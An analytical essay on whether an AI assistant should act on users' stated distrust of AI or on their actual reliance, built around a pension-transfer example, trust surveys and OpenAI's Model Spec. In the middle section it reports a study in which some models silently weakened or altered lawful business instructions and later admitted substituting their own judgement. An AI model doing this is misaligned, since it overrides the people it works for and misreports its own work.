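# Should an AI assistant act on users' stated distrust or on their revealed reliance?

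## People who say they distrust AI and use it anyway

Many people who ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions or carry out tasks also say that they do not trust AI. Their stated distrust is evidence that they want the assistant to hold back, even though they have asked for its help. The people who design and train assistants have to decide whether the distrust or the request should count for more.

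A user might open a chat with "I don't trust AI", then paste in the terms of two pension transfers and ask the assistant to choose one and fill in the form, which the user says is due tonight. A pension transfer, which moves retirement savings from one scheme to another, is often impossible to undo, and a bad choice may not show for twenty years. This makes it a consequential decision, meaning one about health, money, work, law or relationships that is expensive or hard to reverse. The assistant could respond in at least six ways.

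- It could comply: pick a transfer, fill in the form and pass over the remark.
- It could comply with checks, doing the same work but showing which fees and guarantees settled the matter, and marking the lines that the user should compare with the original documents before signing.
- It could ask what the user meant, or what the user needs from the pension, which uses up some of the evening.
- It could hand the choice back, setting out how the two schemes differ and filling in the form once the user has decided.
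- It could refuse, in which case the deadline passes unless the user finds help elsewhere.
- It could argue for its own reliability and try to talk the user out of the distrust.

If a client began by saying "I don't trust advisers", a human adviser might do any of these, though arguing back would be a poor start. The best response depends largely on what the client meant.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

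Everyday speech uses "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour, but here it means only the attitude, the belief that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting it act. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research. Researchers measure the attitude by asking people a blunt question like "Do you trust ChatGPT?" or giving them a scale of many items. They measure the behaviour by observing whether people rely on a system, hand a task to it, or change a judgement after seeing its advice.

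The methods differ because someone has to ask about a belief, whereas reliance can be observed. People's reports of their own reliance are only indirect evidence, since they may misremember or want to seem careful. Stated distrust is therefore what a user says, in a survey or to the assistant, about not trusting AI, and revealed reliance is the dependence on AI that the user's actions show, whatever the user says. The pension user shows both within a minute.

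That user is also delegating, which means handing over a decision or an action, by asking the assistant to choose a scheme and fill in the form. Asking only which scheme charges less would be a request for information. Delegation to AI is still fairly rare. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, France and Argentina. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of the report's researchers, reports that 67% of respondents had not used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, in the previous week, and that 14% had used one for a real task.

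Some philosophers think people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. As Everett and colleagues report the argument, real trust needs a partner with motives and good will, and a machine has neither. That may be right, but the assistant still has to work out what the pension user meant by the remark.

### What the distrust is about

Someone who says "I don't trust AI" may mean that its answers are often wrong. They may also doubt AI companies' motives or how those companies use personal data. Or they may have no complaint about the answers but expect AI to harm society, for instance by destroying jobs.

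These kinds of distrust call for different responses to the pension request. Doubt about the assistant's accuracy is directly relevant to whether it should choose the scheme. Doubt about AI companies affects how much personal information the assistant should ask for, and makes it relevant whether its maker gains from the recommendation. Fear about AI's effect on society is relevant to almost nothing in the form.

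Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked separately about AI's output, its developers and its effects. The poll surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026. When asked "how much of the time" they think they can trust the information AI generates, 21% said most or almost all of the time. When asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% did not know enough to say. More than half (55%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

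People who said they knew more about AI trusted its information more, but were also more likely to express distrust of its leaders. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 25% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who knew hardly anything. In the same two groups, 64% and 29% said that AI's leaders do not represent their interests. Part of that second gap exists because 69% of those who knew hardly anything declined to judge.

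Other surveys measure just one kind of trust and call it trust in AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) relies mainly on whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2026 about trust in businesses' use of AI, and most expressed little or none. The trust question in Gallup's World Poll with Microsoft, which has covered 37 countries so far, is only about accurate information. Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that trust could equally involve safety, fairness, privacy or whether AI serves people's interests (*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

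Worry about AI is an even looser measure of distrust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Majorities thought that AI is advancing too quickly and will put their personal information at risk, while about four in ten used chatbots to search for information. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a national survey from December 2025 in which 70% of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% used it, so at least 47% did both. But a person can worry about what AI will do to children or prices, two of the strongest concerns in Navigator's later polling, and still ask it to plan a budget without contradicting themselves.

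### How common the pattern is

The most direct figure comes from the polling company Ipsos' regular survey of American consumers, in which two in three AI users say they don't trust AI tools but use them anyway (*People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*). The write-up gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The figure most likely dates from September 2025, because a later Ipsos write-up from around mid-February 2026, *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, mentions September as the last time the company asked about use.

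The rest of the Ipsos write-up makes the two-in-three figure look less stark. Most people familiar with AI said they trust it to be accurate, consistent and unbiased. They were less trusting on privacy, which Ipsos suspects is central to the "I use it anyway" feeling. If that is right, many of these users distrust what happens to their data more than they distrust the answers. Only 29% said they don't check the AI's work because they trust it, a figure that excludes people who don't check because checking is tedious.

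The Reuters Institute's nine-country survey conflicts with the Ipsos findings. Simon reports that 75% of people who ask AI factual questions trust its answers, as do 76% of those who ask it for advice, and few in either group said they distrust it. The most likely reason for the conflict is the surveys' wording. A person can distrust "AI tools" as a class and still trust a chatbot's answer about boiler pressure. Everett and colleagues say we should ask of every such survey, "Trust which AI to do what?"

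Even so, people do not seem to use AI because they trust it. When Reuters Institute researchers asked people why they use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 21% chose more reliable information. A user with modest trust and little time, like the pension user with a midnight deadline, would choose faster and easier answers.

Two surveys from the same institute in the same year show how much a survey's set-up affects the level of trust it finds. In the *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers more countries, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. In the nine-country survey, the figure for people who use AI for news was 72%. Among the general public in the *Digital News Report*, a fifth trust chatbots' answers, and in the United Kingdom 6% do, according to Press Gazette.

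The largest study is a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, and the University of Melbourne. Of these people, 66% said they use AI regularly and 46% said they are willing to trust it. Everett and colleagues note that respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI, which writes text and makes images, or AI that manages staff.

### What the surveys leave open

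Quinnipiac's researchers found the contradiction between use and trust "striking". In their survey, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% mostly trusted it. These two percentages alone do not show that the same people use AI and distrust it. The smallest possible overlap between two groups in one sample is the sum of their percentages minus 100. In the KPMG and Melbourne study, 66% use AI regularly and 54% did not say they were willing to trust it, so at least 20% of respondents belong to both groups. Some of that 20% may have no firm view.

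The same sum gives a less clear result for Quinnipiac University's poll. In that poll, 76% said they can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% of adults have used AI for research without mostly trusting it. The sum gives no such minimum for medical advice, because the published totals allow all of the 20% who had asked AI for it to be among the 21% who mostly trust AI. "Only some of the time", the answer of 49%, is also an odd answer to count as distrust, since a careful user might give it as an honest estimate of how often AI is right. The other 27% said "hardly ever", but 27% also volunteered that they had never used AI tools, and the totals don't rule out that these are largely the same people.

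To find out whether the people who distrust AI are also using it, a survey has to ask the same people about both. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did this with 1,090 US adults on 7–9 November 2025. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) lists the trust question as "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" The share who answered some or a lot was 80% among daily users, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among people who never use AI in their personal lives. A good part of the gap between use and trust in the national totals therefore reflects differences between people, since those who distrust AI use it less.

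A fifth of daily users in NORC's sample reported not much trust or none in the information they get from AI. When each group is weighted by its size, roughly a third of all personal users distrust that information, and more than half of those are occasional users. Ipsos found twice that share among Americans, probably in the same autumn. NORC's figure is the better estimate for distrust of accuracy, because NORC asked about information and published its question. Even at the lower figure, about one in five American adults uses AI while distrusting the information it gives.

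These figures also don't show whether using AI leads people to trust it or the reverse. NORC's researchers suggest that familiarity builds confidence. Gallup found the same link across its 37 countries, but Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup cannot tell whether experience makes people comfortable or trusting people use AI more.

A more basic limit is that these researchers asked people about their AI use but did not observe it. "Use" in their tables covers both a person who looked up a recipe and a person who let a chatbot pick a mortgage. People who asked for medical advice may not have followed it. Some people do rely on AI for serious matters. An uninsured woman from North Carolina told a Navigator Research focus group that "AI will tell me if I should see a doctor or not," but she did not say that she distrusts it. A daily user who distrusts AI and checks every answer is acting consistently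 with that distrust. The pension user is a narrower case, a person who voices distrust and then delegates a consequential decision with no time to check it. None of these surveys counts such people, though some experiments have compared what people say about AI advice with what they do with it.

Designers can choose among four ways for an assistant to respond to people who say they distrust AI and use it anyway. Suppose a user says "I don't trust AI" but asks the assistant to choose a pension and fill in the transfer form, which is due tonight. The assistant could act on what the user says, treating the remark as a reason to leave the choice of pension to them. It could act on what the user does, letting the request outweigh the remark. It could take on as much of the decision as its accuracy with pension transfers warrants, so that the user's reliance matches the AI's reliability. Or it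 could do what the user would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts and no deadline.

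## The first answer: act on what the user says

The first answer is that the assistant should treat "I don't trust AI" as binding, or nearly so, even when a request for help follows. Defenders of this view can argue that the user chose to say this to the assistant and can correct it if it misunderstands. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners make sense of one another by assuming that remarks are relevant to the conversation. If so, a user who mentions distrust just before asking for help probably wants that distrust to affect how the assistant helps.

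Behaviour is harder to interpret than what a user says. When a user has accepted an assistant's last ten answers, the assistant can't tell whether the user was satisfied, rushed or resigned to having nothing better. The pension user may have turned to AI because the form is due tonight and every adviser has gone home, so the assistant shouldn't take the request as a sign of confidence in AI.

### Binding a later self

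People sometimes say things now to control what they will do later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten them. This is an example of precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly.

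The social theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses as his model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that binding oneself means setting something up in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about "self-command" in the 1980s, discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during delivery even if she asks for it then. Her doctor may receive two sincere but opposite requests, and Schelling saw no general rule for deciding which to honour.

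An assistant could play the part of Ulysses's crew. Suppose the pension user had saved an instruction during a calm week in spring: "Don't let me commit to anything financial on the day it's due." That would be full precommitment, and an assistant that dropped it at the first impatient message would defeat its purpose. "I don't trust AI" is much weaker. The user says it in the same message as the request and doesn't say how to treat later pleas. It may be left over from a firm resolution, or it may just be a grumble. The Ulysses argument therefore strongly supports following instructions that users write for their later selves, but in the pension case it supports little more than a pause before the form is sent.

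### Who gains if the assistant ignores the remark

AI companies make money when people use their products. An assistant that always let reliance outweigh stated distrust would tend to err in its maker's favour, since each misreading would lead to more use. For the same reason, we wouldn't let a broker who earns commission decide that a client's doubts about brokers don't count.

OpenAI has rules against the cruder forms of this. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to pursue revenue as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may serve them well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them.

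But a model can acquire a bias without having a goal. According to the same post, training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. If training rewarded whatever kept people coming back, a model could learn to ignore expressions of distrust even though nobody at the company wanted that.

The argument has limits, because self-interest could push an assistant either way. A company loses when its assistant botches a pension transfer and the customer leaves or sues, but heavy caution can also protect the company at the user's expense. The possible bias is still a good reason for the assistant to tell the user, in a sentence, how it took the remark instead of settling the ambiguity silently.

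### What acting on the words looks like

For the pension user, honouring the distrust would change the help in five ways.

- The assistant shows its sources. Beside each deciding fee or guarantee, it points to the clause in the pasted terms.
- It states its uncertainty about particular things, for instance that the exit charge depends on a joining date it can't find.
- It confirms before anything irreversible. It can fill in the whole form, but it doesn't submit it until the user has seen which scheme it names and agreed.
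- It leaves the final choice with the user. It can still recommend a scheme, and say what would make the other one better.
- It names a human alternative, such as an independent adviser or the scheme's helpline. Late in the evening that may be no help, so it could also draft a message asking the scheme for a few more days.

Some products already build in the confirmation. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a page of release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI asks this of everyone, whether or not they say they distrust AI. A distrustful user may therefore get no extra confirmation, and their treatment differs more in the sources and in who makes the choice.

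One behaviour easily mistaken for respect is refusing a user who asked for help. The 2025 Spec forbids models to refuse a request unless its ranking of instructions requires them to.

Another mistake is to do worse work, say by filling in the form vaguely or watering down the recommendation without mentioning it. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested for similar behaviour by giving 15 models 145 lawful, clear business orders, such as drafting payment terms or an HR policy, and counting how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without flagging it. Two Claude models did so in 36% of cases on average, and the other 13 models in 6%. In financial and wealth management the figures were 65% and 7%. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of their overrides, they admitted in about three-quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement. The results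 don't show whether voicing distrust makes silent changes more likely, but they do show that some current models make such changes often. A user who distrusts AI has particular reason to object to an edit they weren't told about.

An assistant can also understate its own reliability. "I'm only an AI and could be wrong about any of this" sounds humble, but it doesn't help the user decide which line to check. It can also mislead, because a correctly copied fee doesn't become doubtful when the reader dislikes AI. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August 2026. For the pension user, being clear would mean saying that the fee comparison is reliable but the exit charge is not.

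### How OpenAI's Model Spec would treat the remark

OpenAI published the current version of the Spec, which is built around five core values, on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, so the 2025 text is still a fair guide to that ranking.

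That ranking, the "chain of command", has five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come second, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines, which are defaults about matters such as tone, come last.

An explicit instruction is one that somebody states, and an implicit one is one the model infers from context, background knowledge or the user's history. Implicit cues can override guidelines. In the Spec's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. But only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness. OpenAI's reason is that such changes should stay visible and not happen unnoticed through a model's impressions.

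According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, when two instructions have the same rank, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec gives explicit instructions priority over implicit ones, and then later instructions priority over earlier ones. The October 2025 version adds that if it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The 2026 version has a new section on context, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German trade site KIberblick, reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

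"I don't trust AI" describes the user but doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. If the assistant treated it as an order to stay out of the decision, the order would contradict the user's request to choose a scheme. The rule that later messages override earlier ones wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the user put both in one message. The 2025 Spec advises asking for confirmation before any potentially costly action when messages are contradictory.

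The user's stated distrust could equally be a passing remark, like "I hate flying" from someone booking a flight. A good travel agent books the flight anyway and perhaps offers an aisle seat.

The reading that fits the Spec best treats the remark as a preference about how the task is done, so it doesn't conflict with the request. The assistant should do what the user asked, but cite sources, mark the doubtful points, and stop before the final step. This gives the first answer less weight than its strictest defenders would want. The assistant should still name a scheme, because "choose one" is explicit and "leave the choice to me" is only an inference from the remark. The user makes the final decision, since the assistant fills in the form without sending it.

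The result would be different if the user added an explicit instruction, such as "I don't trust AI, so don't decide this for me", which the assistant should follow. Users can also ask for fewer checks. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. A user could then say "send it without checking with me", but nobody could infer that permission from a statement of distrust.

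KIberblick reports that, under the new section, a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't add warnings to a recipe next week because the user expressed distrust tonight, or treat a task delegated tonight as standing permission to handle the user's pension.

OpenAI's new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". An assistant could take that as permission to treat a user's request as the real wish and the stated distrust as noise. The warning rules out that guess, and also the opposite one, that the distrust is sincere and the request a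 moment of weakness. Both passages describe OpenAI's aims, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Objections and replies

A general attitude may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a user who distrusts AI because of lost jobs may be happy to have a chatbot compare two fee tables. Defenders can reply that the assistant doesn't know which kind of distrust it is facing, and that one mistake is worse than the other. If it shows sources to someone who was worried about jobs, that person skims a few extra lines. If it ignores someone who doubted its accuracy, that person may put their retirement fund in the wrong scheme. This reply is convincing for a pension but weak for a recipe, where a mistake only spoils a dinner. The first answer is therefore less simple than "follow the words", because the assistant should give the user's remark more weight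 as the decision becomes more consequential.

A more damaging objection is that the request is also something the user said. The case for acting on the user's words began with the difference between what a user tells the assistant and what the assistant merely observes, yet the pension user typed both the remark about distrust and the request. Defenders can't rely on the comparison with Ulysses, whose crew were right to ignore his begging because he had told them in advance how to treat it. The pension user has given no such order. Their better reply is that the assistant can honour both sentences, and that only the remark is at risk of neglect, since any assistant will notice a request to fill in a form. They should also accept that the user can withdraw the remark at any time, simply by saying "I know what I said, go ahead."

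The objection is weaker when the user's behaviour isn't meant to communicate anything. Suppose a user says at first that they distrust AI, then accepts every draft for a month without opening a single source. The user did none of this to tell the assistant something, so the original argument for acting on the user's words applies in full.

Extra checks also burden a user who wanted the job done. With an hour left, a page of caveats may be worse than a plain answer, and people who reject good advice end up worse off. The 2025 Spec also warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Defenders can answer that respecting distrust requires very few interruptions. The assistant can do all the work first and stop once, just before the form is submitted, showing the figures that matter to the decision on the same screen. That takes a minute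 or two. A user who finds even this tiresome can say so, which gives the assistant a newer and more explicit statement to act on.

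## The second answer: act on what the user does

The second answer is that an assistant should go by what people do with it and give little or no weight to general remarks about distrust. The pension user asked the assistant to choose a scheme and fill in the form, so it should do both, with the same checks it would offer someone who had never mentioned AI. If the user has let it handle money matters for months, it should take that as a sign that they want it to continue.

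Economists have long preferred evidence from what people do, because people usually have to give something up to make a choice but not to state a preference. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a survey at one company in which two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did, so ignoring their plans would have given a better prediction of their savings.

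### Choices as evidence

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preferences by choices instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts. In the simplest version, a person finds X at least as good as Y if they ever choose X from a set of options that also contains Y. This only works if the person's choices are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference, for example, rules out choosing tea when coffee is available and choosing coffee but not tea from another menu that offers both.

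Later economists turned the idea into a tool for prediction. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency rule recovers everything the older theory implied about consumer demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a limited list of a person's choices to build a utility function, which scores options by how much the person prefers them. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024). An assistant could predict someone's choices in much the same way from a record of their past decisions.

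Beck separates this research programme from two stronger claims, that economists should use no evidence except choices and that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Someone who wants assistants to follow behaviour needs only the weaker claim that choices are usually better evidence than what people say.

The pension user could have picked a scheme unaided, asked only for a comparison of fees, or phoned the scheme in the morning and risked missing the deadline. They delegated instead, so by Samuelson's definition delegating is at least as good to this user as any of those options. The user can think a chatbot unreliable and still prefer it to their own reading of two dense documents late at night.

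The best argument from supporters of the second answer is that users know about their own distrust when they decide to ask, so they have already taken it into account. An assistant that becomes more cautious because of the remark about distrust counts it twice. The user typed both the remark and the request, but only the request commits them to anything, because their retirement savings move if the assistant acts on it.

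Behaviour is also convenient evidence. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI system can observe it directly and respond in real time, without waiting for instructions.

### Testing prompts against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in an experiment. They recruited American adults online and analysed 267 of them, leaving out people who wrote useless prompts or pasted text into them. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for a well-known quirk in how people treat risk. Many people prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under standard theory, this is inconsistent because both chances fell by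 the same proportion.

Next, the subjects wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it. Ellis and Huang gave each subject's 13 choices to one agent and the prompt to another. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and each predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs. The subjects then made those choices themselves, without knowing that their choices would be used to judge the predictions. A subject's bonus could depend on either agent's picks, so subjects had a financial incentive to write a good prompt.

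| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices matched the subject's prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for the quirk. Claude's prompts did about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but that people struggle to do it. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' prompts. Claude was working from the choices, though, so its prompts are really those choices put into words. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the subjects'.

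Subjects varied a good deal around these averages. Choices were the better guide for 46% of subjects and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. For the quarter of subjects who showed none of the inconsistency described above, the two were about equally good. Choices had a smaller advantage among people who were comfortable with AI. Ellis and Huang think these people may be more able or willing to write informative prompts. If so, people who are uneasy with AI may also be worse at telling it what they want.

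Subjects also had to say which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. An assistant therefore can't rely on the answer to a question like "Should I go by what you tell me or by what you've done before?"

Finally, Ellis and Huang tested agents when the two sources favored different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest that training explains the difference, because Anthropic's method puts more emphasis on users' stated goals, but they didn't test this. GPT's even split seems inconsistent with OpenAI's rule that explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, although a prompt like "take the safer bet" may not determine the choice in every pair. Two assistants could quite possibly treat the same pension user differently without anyone having decided that they should.

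### How far the results reach

The experiment scored agents against the subjects' later choices, which favours revealed preference. Past choices are likely to predict similar choices, including any mistakes a person keeps making. If someone wrote "no long shots" because they regretted taking them, and then took another, an agent that followed the prompt would lose a point, though it may have done what the person wanted. Ellis and Huang accept that when people's words and choices diverge, for instance because they give too much weight to the present, their true preferences may be unclear.

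The gap is also small. With no information about the subject, Claude predicted 65% of choices. The prompt, a few hurried sentences, raised that by six percentage points, and the choices raised it by nine. The prompt therefore helped two-thirds as much, even though the test favours choices.

The lottery choices also weren't decisions about trust, because the subjects knew the odds and the prizes and didn't have to judge whether a machine was reliable. The pension user was talking about the assistant itself, and may never have transferred a pension before, let alone 13 times. The assistant could learn little from their history of accepting email drafts about how they want it to treat their retirement fund.

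A study of AI writing help comes closer to ordinary use. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have AI draft. Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had made no difference to their 750 choices. The effort of composing the email had mattered most. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than one that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule that used weights from their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

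The people least comfortable with AI misjudged themselves most. All of them ranked urgency first (an average rank of exactly 1.00), which suggests that the group was small. The pension user might likewise sincerely say that they are only asking because of the deadline, when they would have handed over the dull comparison anyway. But Lai and colleagues also scored both rules by how well they matched people's choices, and nobody in their study sent an email or had anything to lose.

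Research on risk supports giving more weight to what people say. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews ways of fitting an AI agent to its user's attitude to risk. It concludes that real behaviour is a better guide than hypothetical choices, but that people's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices among lotteries. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their attitude to risk. "I don't trust AI" is a general self-description, and the request to choose a pension is real behaviour, so this research gives the assistant reason to take both seriously.

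### Why a choice can mislead

Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would predict her later choices badly. To infer what someone wants from a choice, we have to know what they thought they were choosing. The pension user may believe that the assistant has looked up the schemes' current charges, or that they can cancel the transfer next week. If either belief is false, their request doesn't show that they want what they are about to get.

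The philosopher Johanna Thoma responds to this objection in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She argues that the theory's supporters need to admit beliefs only when describing the options a person is choosing between, and can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. That may save the theory for economists, but it doesn't justify ignoring what users tell an assistant. Distrust is a belief too, so a user who voices it tells the assistant something it needs to know to interpret the request. This is one reason to use words and behaviour together.

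The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to using one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what ought to happen and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked in 1977 (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). People also act from habit, convention and moral commitment, sometimes against their own interests. An employee may use an AI assistant every day because the rest of the team does, so their reliance shows little about whether they think the assistant serves them well.

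Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, also argues that nobody can judge whether a person's choices are consistent without looking at something outside those choices, such as the person's aims or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but who goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine. This breaks the weak axiom, but leaving isn't foolish, because the guest has learned something about the host from the new offer. Similarly, a user might let an assistant choose their pension, but decide to choose for themselves after the app adds a button that lets the assistant move the money without asking. They haven't changed their mind about pensions, but have become wary of the product because of the button.

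Gabriel raises a related difficulty for AI systems that try to learn people's goals by watching them. Many goals can fit the same behaviour, as with the user who accepts ten answers in a row. Without assumptions about how rational the user is, more observation may not show which goal the user has. Behaviour is also least informative about rare situations, because the system has few observations of them. Gabriel gives the example of emergencies, and a pension transfer is another.

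Even if an assistant inferred a user's preference perfectly, it would still need a reason to defer to it. Gabriel calls satisfying revealed preferences at best "a very weak proxy" for something like happiness or autonomy. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance, addiction, or too little concern for the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and these don't deserve automatic support. The pension case raises little concern about other people, but the risk that the user will choose something that harms them is serious.

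His most troubling objection is that preferences adapt to circumstances. People with few opportunities often learn to want less, so their choices can reflect deprivation more than desire. The uninsured woman who told Navigator Research that AI would tell her whether to see a doctor may have adapted in this way. If she asks a chatbot about every symptom, her record will look like a strong preference for chatbots over doctors. An assistant that followed the record would stop mentioning the low-cost clinic that she might prefer to both. Her reliance shows that AI is the best option she thinks she has, which is a reason to help her but not to assume she wants nothing better.

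### When to discount a choice

Beshears and colleagues allow that the employees who undersaved may have meant what they said and then failed to act on it. To separate such failures from real preferences, they name five conditions under which people's choices are a poor guide to their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and choices between now and later.

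Passive choice means accepting whatever happens if one does nothing. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. When the same companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members after six months. So many employees' real preferences are unlikely to have depended on the form. The pension user actively chose to write their request, but they may choose passively afterwards if the assistant puts a scheme's name on the form and they sign without reading it. The signature then mostly reflects the assistant's choice of scheme.

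Almost every consequential decision that people delegate is complex, and that is often why they delegate it. Complexity leads people to put off choosing and to misjudge the options when they do choose. In company retirement plans, every ten additional funds offered was associated with a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees who joined. Delegating a complicated comparison can be sensible, so the pension user isn't necessarily wrong to ask, but the complexity makes it harder for them to tell whether the assistant has chosen well.

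Users' experience varies more from task to task. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each fee makes them a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. They learn because the bill arrives quickly. Someone who has used an assistant to sort their email every day for a year has had similar feedback, so their continued reliance is decent evidence that it suits them. Reliance on an assistant for a pension transfer is weaker evidence, because the user doesn't quickly find out how well it went.

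The influence of marketing is harder to assess. Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by as much as tenfold, and Beshears and colleagues attribute part of people's willingness to pay the higher fees to branding. AI companies advertise their assistants too, but an assistant can't tell whether advertising influenced a particular request. That possibility is a reason not to treat heavy use as proof that users benefit. It also matters when companies decide whether to reward models for usage and engagement.

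The fifth condition, choosing between now and later, fits the pension user well. Beshears and colleagues imagine a person who gives everything after today half its normal weight. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. Months ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future and count for half, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person doesn't do it. If the task is reading the pension terms, the user might sincerely plan in spring to read them and then delegate on the night they are due. The two decisions reveal opposite preferences, and the assistant can't tell from the choices alone which one it should respect.

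Beshears and colleagues add that choices deserve more weight when people are confident in them. Investors who picked low-fee index funds, for example, were more confident than those who picked expensive ones. A user who says "I don't trust AI" may lack confidence in their choice to use it, which would be a reason to give the request less weight, or they may doubt the assistant and still be sure that using it is their best option tonight. The assistant would have to ask to find out which is true.

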